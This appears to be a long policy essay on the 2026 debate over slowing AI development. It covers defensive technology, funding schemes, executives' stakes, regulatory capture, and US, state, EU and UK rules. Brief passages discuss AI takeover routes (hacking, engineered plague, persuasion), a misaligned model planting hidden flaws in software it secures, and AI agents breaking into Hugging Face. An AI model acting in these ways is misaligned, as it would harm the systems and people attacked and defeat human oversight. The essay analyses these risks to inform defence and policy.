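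They use phishing emails to explain where defences belong. A model asked to write a persuasive message about a bank account cannot tell whether the message is honest, but an email filter can check who sent it and where the link leads. The argument is strong when applied to many everyday crimes but much weaker for a lethal virus, because people may already be infected by the time a defender notices it.

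In a guide published in September 2025, both authors clarified that a "normal" technology could still have very large and unpredictable effects. Two months later, they wrote a joint essay with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others who expect superintelligence much sooner. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be normal. They therefore disagree mostly about when strong AGI will arrive and how quickly people will hand over important work to it.

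The attack on Hugging Face partly supports each side. Most of it came from an unreleased model, so the slow spread of AI through the economy protected nobody. But Hugging Face still needed good defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor would advise. Buterin would build the same defences and keep the option of a pause in case they failed.

### Can anyone separate defence from attack?

Air filters are almost purely defensive, but an AI that finds flaws in software gives the same list to a defender and a thief. The outcome then depends on who gets the AI first and how completely they use it. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, its makers find and repair 95, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of the others. The attacker has a 41% chance of finding at least one. If the makers repair 99, that chance falls to 10%. Defenders get most of the benefit from the last few repairs, which may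 also be the hardest.

Software makers can use AI to find and fix flaws in a program before anybody else sees it. Restricted releases of AI models, such as that of Claude Mythos, give a similar head start to people who maintain existing systems. This does little for an organisation that cannot install the fixes, such as a small hospital with old equipment that its manufacturer no longer supports.

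The evidence from 2026 does not establish whether AI has helped cyber attackers or defenders more. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which also used AI to defend itself. Anthropic has repaired thousands of flaws in its own systems, but it has far more money and expertise than most potential victims. The dispute over GLM-5.3 is also inconclusive, and the number of repairs is hard to compare with the number of known attacks. It would be more useful to know what share of flaws attackers exploit before ordinary organisations install the repair, and whether that share is rising.

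### Who pays for defence?

Clean air in a station protects everyone who passes through, including people who paid nothing towards the filters. Economists call such things public goods, and markets supply too few of them. Buterin wants to fund them without giving a central planner the power to choose. One method he has worked on is quadratic funding, in which a shared fund adds to people's donations so that a project receives

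(√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²,

where each c is one person's donation. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000. If one person gives $100, it gets only $100. The method rewards wide support, but someone who can pose as 100 people gets the larger sum, so it depends on checking identities.

Buterin acknowledges that the method can become a popularity contest in which obscure but essential software gets nothing. Under his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a result, and by how much. He considers such comparisons easier than valuing a project from scratch. When people were asked for such a value in a well-known study, they offered about $80 whether the money would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. Jurors answer only a random sample of the questions. Anyone may submit an AI model to answer the rest, and the models whose answers best match the jurors'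 determine how the money is divided.

These schemes may suit open-source software, but air filters for every school would cost far more than voluntary donations are likely to raise. Governments can pay for the filters through taxes, as they do for clean water, and building codes can require landlords to install them. That gives a central authority some power, though much less than a freedom tag would.

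### What if AI is the attacker?

Buterin considers three ways an AI might take over the world. It could hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. Each corresponds to one of his areas of defence.

Strong defences in every area might still not be enough. If there were three areas, each with a 90% chance of stopping the AI, and the AI needed to get past the defences in only one, it would succeed 27% of the time. With 99% protection in each, it would still succeed 3% of the time. If it had to both hack a laboratory and defeat the biological defences, its chance of success would fall to 1% with 90% protection in each. Defences therefore help most when an attacker has to get through several in a row. A superintelligence might also find a route that nobody had thought to defend.

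People have usually learned to defend themselves only after being harmed, which does not help against an attack that leaves no survivors. Air filters and secure software at least do not require knowing the attacker's plan in advance.

AI will probably build many of the defences, and a misaligned model could leave a hidden flaw in the software it was supposed to secure. Formal verification partly addresses this, because a small, simple program can check a proof even if its author is untrustworthy. People still have to make sure the proof covers the right requirements.

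None of this protects people who willingly give an AI control. Buterin favours building AI as a tool for now and later connecting it closely to human brains, so that superintelligence would combine people and machines. But a company whose AI waited for people to think might lose to one whose AI did not. If so, keeping humans involved would still require an agreement between rivals.

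## What do founders, investors and researchers want, and what do they stand to gain?

Any agreement between rivals would depend on a few people with a great deal of money or power at stake. The table gives the positions of nine of them. The 2026 positions come mostly from The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, which sorted executives and politicians into camps in September.

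| Person | 2023 | 2025 | Late 2026 | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime | Fought a plan to bar state AI laws | Wants a law that slows frontier development | A founder's shares in Anthropic |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Asked the Senate for a licensing agency | Opposed government approval before release | Wants limits on superintelligence | Runs OpenAI; said in 2023 that he owned no shares in it |
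| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | Signed the pause letter, then launched xAI | Joined the Trump administration for a time | Agrees with Amodei; wants rivals to test each other's models | Owns a large part of a competing developer |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Signed the statement on extinction | Suggested an international laboratory with inspectors | Supports pacing, with details to settle | His laboratory's place within Google |
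| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Published Llama 2 | Promised superintelligence for everyone, but less openness | Sees concentration as the real danger | Controls Meta |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | His company backed licences for the most capable models | Dismissed claims of reaching AGI as "benchmark hacking" | Supports "deliberate pacing" and wide access | Microsoft's cloud business and its share of OpenAI |
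| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Warned that limits on chip exports would hurt American firms | Called those limits a failure | Rejects new AI laws | Nvidia shares |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | Argued that slowing AI would cost lives | Helped fund Leading the Future | Opposes regulation | His firm's AI investments |
| David Sacks, adviser to Trump | Venture investor with no government post | White House AI adviser; accused Anthropic of regulatory capture | Rejects Amodei's plan | Influence with Trump; technology investments |

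Five of the nine now favour some form of slower pace. Four of those five develop frontier models, and the fifth, Nadella, runs a company that owned about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. The opponents mostly sell chips or invest in many AI companies. Self-interest could explain this split, because an established developer loses little if everybody slows down, while a chip seller loses orders. But the heads of the laboratories also see test results for unreleased models, so they may be better informed. Neither explanation fits Zuckerberg well, since he opposes a slower pace even though Meta trains large models too.

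Sacks has both a political and a financial stake. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he and his firm still held stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. He denied any conflict of interest.

Power is also at stake. Amodei often describes to his staff a future in which AI companies have the power of nation-states, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*. He told CBS in September that he would consider some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, but worried that any single government could abuse the technology as easily as a company could. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build such AI at all.

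### Why did Altman change his mind?

Two years after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By mid-2025 he was arguing that even major advances would be gradual and manageable. In September 2026 he said it might be time to slow down.

He may have changed his mind because of new evidence. By 2025, several generations of stronger models had caused no disaster, but in July 2026 his own company's agents attacked Hugging Face. He also had a commercial reason. OpenAI had to stop some of its work to improve its safeguards, so a slowdown that applied to its rivals would keep it from falling behind. Politics may have mattered too, since he softened his position when a new administration wanted speed and hardened it around the time that Senator Josh Hawley began a formal investigation of the attack.

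He had expressed part of his present view on pace by February 2023, when he wrote that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the compute they used for new models. He has been much less consistent about who should make the rules. In September he called for American regulation and an agreement between Washington and Beijing (Gonzalez, 2026, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*), but his November plan relied on an agreement among laboratories.

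### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle used an old law against selling alcohol on Sundays to explain how regulation wins support. Baptists wanted the law for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while repeating only the Baptists' arguments.

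Andreessen applied the distinction between Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his June 2023 essay. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of approved suppliers. He warned that the bootleggers tend to win, citing the banking reform after 2008, which in his view helped the largest banks grow. He also said that anyone who receives a salary or grant for warning about AI is probably a bootlegger. The same standard would apply to people paid to oppose regulation. Accelerationists have a similar coalition, in which open-source developers argue from principle while chip sellers and investors stand to profit.

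Yandle's theory is more useful for examining the details of a rule than for deciding whether to have one. Anthropic answers the charge of regulatory capture by pointing out that the laws it has supported exempt small developers. The exemption protects startups, but not a mid-sized rival that grows too large to qualify. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) paraphrases Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, as arguing that rules aimed only at frontier laboratories let the incumbents "close the club behind them". He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

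The effect of Amodei's speed limit on competition would depend on its wording. If the wait applied only to models beyond the current frontier, it would hold back the leader while others caught up, so the leader would have little reason to want it. If the wait applied whenever any company improved on its own earlier models, it would slow everyone and help preserve the current ranking. A limit on capability could also preserve a lead if only the richest companies could afford the safeguards needed to exceed it.

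Critics also ask who would do the checking. Amodei named two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, and some people think Anthropic is too close to both. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley told Huang and Isaac that the evaluators "can't be anyone they know". That would rule out many qualified people, because the field is small, but a regulator, rather than the companies, could choose and pay the evaluators.

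### What does Sacks say?

Sacks made the charge long before the pacing essays. On a podcast in May 2025, he accepted that loss of control and widespread job losses were legitimate concerns but said Anthropic exaggerated them to serve an agenda, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In October 2025, he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

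In the summer of 2026, Hassabis proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Nadella praised the idea. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to wait in line for tests while China went ahead.

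When Amodei called for pacing in September, Sacks replied that the companies could most easily avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to build it. He thought that demanding their preferred regulations in exchange would look like blackmail. He was right that no law prevents a company from stopping, but an agreement among rivals to stop could break competition law.

Anthropic then delayed a training run without waiting for a law. Sacks focused on the company's lobbying in his response to the essay of 30 November. "Is Dario unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for?" he asked, and said the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious". The question was fair, because a draft bill had leaked six weeks earlier.

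### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). It would also have overridden some state laws. In June, Anthropic had said states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

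Many safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was less critical. In comments reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he thought Anthropic deserved some credit for proposing more than other frontier laboratories had, although a bill already before Congress was stronger. He also saw an innocent reason for limiting the government's emergency powers, since a president who disliked an AI company could abuse them. Anthropic had grounds to fear this, because in June the administration had forced it to suspend its newest models for nearly three weeks.

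The draft is weak evidence for the kind of capture Sacks describes. He predicts rules so burdensome that smaller companies cannot compete, whereas the safety advocates complained that the draft's rules were too light. A light federal law that overrode stricter state laws would benefit OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as Anthropic. Anthropic therefore seems to have acted in its own interest, but more to protect itself from governments than from competitors.

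Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company eventually wanted. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to revise the provisions on state laws. Amodei went further in his November essay, writing that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to exceed them in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability. The revised bill will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants than the essay is.

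The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture for a different reason. According to UA.News, he says real capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the AI debate is public and most people distrust the industry. But Anthropic had shown its draft to only a few congressional offices before it leaked.

### How can outsiders tell whether someone is sincere?

People's actions are better evidence of their beliefs when they have to give something up to act. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an executive believes AI is dangerous. If 90% of believers would call for regulation, and 60% of the others would do so because they expected to profit, then a call for regulation raises the chance that the executive is a believer only to 60%. If 30% of believers would give up a large sum to act on the belief, but only 3% of the others would, then giving up the money raises the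 chance to 91%. Support for rules that would bind the speaker is also evidence of sincerity, as is lobbying that matches public statements.

Anthropic has made some sacrifices before any law required it to. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company's six-week delay is hard to verify, since Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before it sold its shares. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce revenue. Amodei says the company probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June.

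Anthropic has continued to release products, however, launching Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first pacing essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. When Amodei announced the delay, the share price rose by 15.9% in a day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The announcement may not have caused the rise, because investors could already have read about the delay and index funds had to buy the shares that day, but the rise does suggest that caution has not yet cost shareholders much. A better test will come when a delay would reduce a quarter's sales. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week, compares Anthropic's position with Facebook's after its 2012 listing, when Zuckerberg kept invoking the company's mission while adding harmful features to hold users' attention.

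Two California bills tested whether AI companies would support rules that bind them. In 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to weaken SB 1047, partly by limiting the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they amended it, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Musk supported it, although it could have applied to xAI. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a lighter transparency law. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European schemes instead.

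Anthropic therefore has the better record of the two, but endorsing SB 53 was a small concession because it already published a safety framework. Both when it questioned SB 1047 and in its 2026 draft, Anthropic preferred disclosure to giving officials broad powers to intervene early. Amodei's November proposal to let a regulator block training would be a considerable change if Anthropic's lobbyists pursued it.

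### Where does the political money go?

Leading the Future, the fund that Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman support, said it raised $125 million in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift supports Anthropic's public position, but it also helps politicians whose rules might suit the company. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 in a year promoting data centres in California. The company can support both data centres and pacing AI development because it needs chips to serve customers as well as to train models, but a company short of chips also stands to gain from both.

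OpenAI does not fit the lobbying test well. Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's essay on limiting superintelligence while supporting a fund that campaigns against advocates of regulation. He could argue that he wants laboratories to agree on limits but opposes states imposing them. The money is also his own rather than OpenAI's. But politicians will probably care more about the fund than the essay, because the fund can affect whether they keep their seats.

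Andreessen's donations match his public statements, but both also suit his investments, so they are weak evidence of what he would support if it cost him money.

### What does Nvidia gain from speed?

Huang argues that market forces already keep AI companies in check. Mint reports that in September he advised them to "run as fast as you can", but to stop if they thought a product was unsafe. If a slowdown reduced Nvidia's data-centre sales by a tenth, the company would lose almost $11 billion of revenue a quarter and, at its latest gross margin, about $8 billion of gross profit. His opposition to limits on chip exports also serves Nvidia's interest in selling more chips, as does his support for open models, since many people who run their own copies will need Nvidia's chips.

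In September Huang accused the laboratories of emphasising security problems because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. The suspicion is partly reasonable, but the attack on Hugging Face was a poor way to advertise, because it was an embarrassing failure that lost OpenAI time and drew a Senate investigation.

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, and the board reinstated him on November 23, according to *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026). Mowshowitz wrote that when Huang later testified before Congress, he reportedly answered mostly that he did not know or recall.

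Zuckerberg makes a similar argument about markets. He thinks customers will prefer trustworthy agents and companies face significant liability if their models cause harm. He says Meta delayed its Muse models over safety and security concerns as part of its ordinary work. Meta's willingness to accept that setback supports his claim that a company can be careful without a law requiring it, but it doesn't show that every company will be, or that a company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

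These arguments may be right even if the people making them stand to profit. Motives matter more when outsiders must take someone's word for a fact, such as how much faster AI research has become inside Anthropic. The company has a reason to exaggerate this to investors, so METR's outside review in October was useful. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. The estimate still depended on internal data that Anthropic chose to share.

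### Do employees agree with their employers?

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI company employees to the American government, had more than 1,100 signatures at launch and later passed 1,300. Amodei's September essay links to it, so these employees and at least one employer were close on the general aim. The letter does not show what most staff think. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, so even if all 1,300 signatories worked there, they would be only about a quarter of its workforce.

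Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, disagreed with both. He wrote in September that AI's developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", Mint reported. His posts received more than 100 million views, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Nearly all of Anthropic's employees became millionaires when the company listed two months later, so he probably gave up a lot of money. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that his forecast is accurate.

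Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition, after it became public, and he kept the shares. Such agreements may also reduce the criticism that the public hears from former employees.

Staff and employers have also disagreed about specific laws. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, asked California's governor to sign SB 1047. All three of those companies opposed the bill.

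Some employees want to give AI more power than their employers say they want to. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late November that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent systems. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he believed people should surrender their free will to AI. Nobody has published a survey of the company's staff on the question. A former employee told *The Washington Post* that many colleagues think it responsible for Anthropic to acquire more power, because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. People who share Coxon's view have more reason to leave than those colleagues do, so an AI company's staff may become more favourable to its plans over time.

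### What pace do AI researchers prefer?

The best survey evidence covers a much wider group than the staff of the leading companies. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people in October 2023 who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. Among other things, they were asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

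| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress (38.4%) than slower progress (34.7%). Respondents had to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so their answers should not reflect a fear of losing to a competitor. The results are considerably uncertain because the response rate was low. Among everyone contacted, the share who wanted slower progress would be about 26% if 25% of non-respondents wanted it, and about 43% if 45% did.

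Researchers can want more safety work without wanting a slower pace. In the same survey, about 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. In a March 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, about 70% of respondents opposed halting research aimed at AGI until people could fully control such systems. The report drew on 475 responses, mostly from academics.

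Both surveys predate AI agents breaking into Hugging Face and Anthropic's report that Claude led a quarter of its research. Altman and Amodei both changed their views on pace after those developments began, and many researchers may have done the same. A new survey could repeat the 2023 question and report separately on people who work at frontier companies, whose views the published averages don't show.

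## What do governments want, and what have they done?

A government, unlike a company, can make every developer in its country slow down. Most governments want their country to lead in AI, and each of their main incentives can favour either speed or caution.

| Incentive | How it can favour speed | How it can favour caution |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A rival's armed forces may get better AI first | AI agents may attack hospitals or power grids |
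| Growth | AI companies and data centres bring investment | A serious accident could frighten customers and investors |
| Votes | New jobs please voters | Lost jobs and higher electricity bills anger them |
| Fear of blame | No leader wants to have lost the race | No leader wants to have ignored warnings before a disaster |
| Lack of expertise | Officials may believe companies that call a rule unworkable | Officials may demand outside tests because they can't judge a model themselves |

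Fear of blame probably leads governments to favour speed until something goes badly wrong. Officials who slow AI development can be blamed if share prices fall, but they cannot prove that they prevented a disaster. President Trump regards the AI industry as an engine of the American stock market, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In September, Garekar wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

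The companies know the most about their own systems but also have a commercial interest in the rules, as Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) points out. Governments could hire their own experts, but the American government's AI standards centre gets only about $10 million a year, an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If each expert cost $250,000 a year, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers, while Anthropic has more than 4,000 employees.

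### Why is it hard to regulate at the right time?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

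Lawmakers have already had to rework AI laws that were drafted too early. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 and sorted AI systems mainly by use. ChatGPT came out the next year and had no single use, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before the original took effect.

Acting late has disadvantages too. If a town turns against data centres, state law may protect the projects it has already approved. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in the two years that a legislature might spend on a bill.

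Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily correct. A duty to report incidents fits this advice well because it imposes little burden and gives officials information they need for stricter rules later. A permanent ban would be hard to correct, as would publishing a dangerous model.

### What does each government control?

| Government | What it mainly controls | How |
|---|---|---|
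| United States | Exports of advanced chips | Licences and bans |
| California and New York | What frontier developers disclose | Published safety plans, incident reports and fines |
| European Union | General-purpose models sold in Europe | Legal duties, tests, withdrawals and fines |
| United Kingdom | Very little at the frontier | Tests that companies agree to |
| China | AI services offered to the public | Registration, security assessments and content rules |

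None of these governments makes developers get permission before they train a frontier model, as Amodei's strictest critics would like.

### Trump rejects a slowdown

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

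In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace. Trump refused two days later, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. His main reason was China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, in remarks collected in The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*. He also called the renewed safety concerns a "hoax".

Trump was less dismissive by 19 November, when he spoke to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which used press pool reports, gives the phrase as "robust regulation". The difference matters because a president who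 objects only to international rules might still sign an American law.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. A company that ignored an auditor would not break the law, so the accord depends on the companies' good faith and their fear of embarrassment.

The federal government can make a company suspend its models even without a general safety law, as Anthropic had to do with its newest models in June. But without a law specifying when officials may do this, companies have little idea what to expect.

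### Should Washington or the states make the rules?

Congress has passed no general AI law, so states have written their own. Since 2016, California has enacted more AI rules than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

| State law | Who must comply | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers |
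| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, HB 3773 (since January 2026) | Employers who use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion | Tell workers about it and avoid discrimination |

California also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find from using their own models internally. This requirement is relevant to cases like the Hugging Face attack, which involved an unreleased model. But none of the three laws creates a regulator that approves models before release. The Illinois law covers employers rather than developers, so it wouldn't apply to a dangerous model unless an employer used it on workers.

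Supporters of preemption want one national law to override rules like these. According to Mintz's *2026 AI Policy And Semiconductor Outlook* (2026), several attempts failed in 2025, including a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove from a budget bill. Republicans tried again in November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

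Trump then acted alone, using an executive order on 11 December 2025 to direct the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also threatened to deny states with "onerous" laws money from an estimated $21 billion in broadband funds, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). A president cannot repeal a state law, and states can keep enforcing theirs until a court stops them, as Wilson Elser's *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* (2026) explains. The pressure may still have influenced Colorado, which rewrote its law while facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, though it had already postponed the law once.

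In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would block state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of their bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill would set a minimum that states could exceed (a floor) rather than a limit they could not (a ceiling).

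Suppose one state makes developers report serious incidents within 24 hours, another has no rule, and Congress is considering a limit of 72 hours.

| What Congress does | Limit in the strict state | Limit in the other state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 hours | None |
| Blocks state laws without replacing them | None | None |
| Sets a ceiling of 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Sets a floor of 72 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |

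This is a dispute about whether to centralise control of the rules. Letting every state legislate has a drawback similar to the unilateralist's curse. A company that sells nationwide may have to follow the strictest state's law everywhere, so that state's legislators would be setting rules for people who can't vote for them. If each of the 50 states had an independent 2% chance in a given year of passing a badly mistaken law with national effects, the chance that at least one did would be about 64%.

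A single national rule carries the opposite risk, because if companies persuaded Congress to pass a weak law that barred stricter state rules, no state could correct it. States can also learn from one another. New York's final law, for example, closely follows California's. A federal minimum would still let a state overreach, but it would also leave the others free to act.

California and New York exempt small developers from the heaviest duties in their AI laws. The usual complaint about a patchwork of laws, that small companies can't afford to follow them all, therefore doesn't apply to those duties, though it is a fair objection to rules for every employer who uses AI.

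A federal floor would also cause disputes. If a state required reports within 24 hours but exempted models used only inside a company, someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists who would decide this as an open question.

### Chip exports

The US government has been much more willing to restrict China's access to chips than to restrict American developers. It has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though Trump loosened the limits to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell processors. The Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records cited in Radar Online's *Republican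 Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Many of those chips may never have reached China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese orders for the H200 were scarce, and Nvidia says it has stopped selling the chip there.

On 16 November the department also restricted shipments to overseas data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

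Congress wants to go further with three bills.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported chips or check stocks of them |
| Match Act | Tighten limits on chipmaking equipment and press allied countries to do the same |

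Negotiators have agreed to attach all three measures to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the last senator whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the bill and Trump has to sign it, but a defence bill has become law every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said that Trump would have to sign because he wants the military spending. Anthropic and OpenAI support all three measures, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

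A former congressman argues against them in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to regulate exports of commercial satellites as weapons, to keep the technology from China. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

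The satellite case is a good warning about controls that buyers can easily avoid. His figures for Huawei are weaker evidence, because the company's sales grew while the Commerce Department was approving exports in the hundreds of thousands. China's government also wants its own chip industry and would have reason to favour Huawei whatever the US government did.

Export controls protect the American lead without slowing American developers. Tracking chips could also support an international slowdown, because inspectors would need to know where the chips are. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use software that can locate its chips, which makes that objection harder to believe.

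### Europe can withdraw a model

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of the developer's annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined $600 million, while the maximum fine under California's law is $1 million per violation.

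Europe's rules also cover more models, because their strictest duties begin at a tenth of California's computing threshold. Developers that launched a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so it is poorly suited to regulating experiments that stay inside a laboratory.

European governments have delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that selects job applicants or assesses borrowers. Those duties were due in August 2026 and will now begin in December 2027. Duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow in August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and many European leaders worried that the rules would hold back their own industry. The delay does not affect the Commission's power to order a frontier model off the market.

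The delay fits European incentives fairly well. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so strict rules for them have little effect on European companies, while rules for everyday uses of AI would affect banks and manufacturers across Europe.

### Britain tests models and wants a global pact

The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. Companies let it test their models, but no law requires them to. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto but has not yet introduced them.

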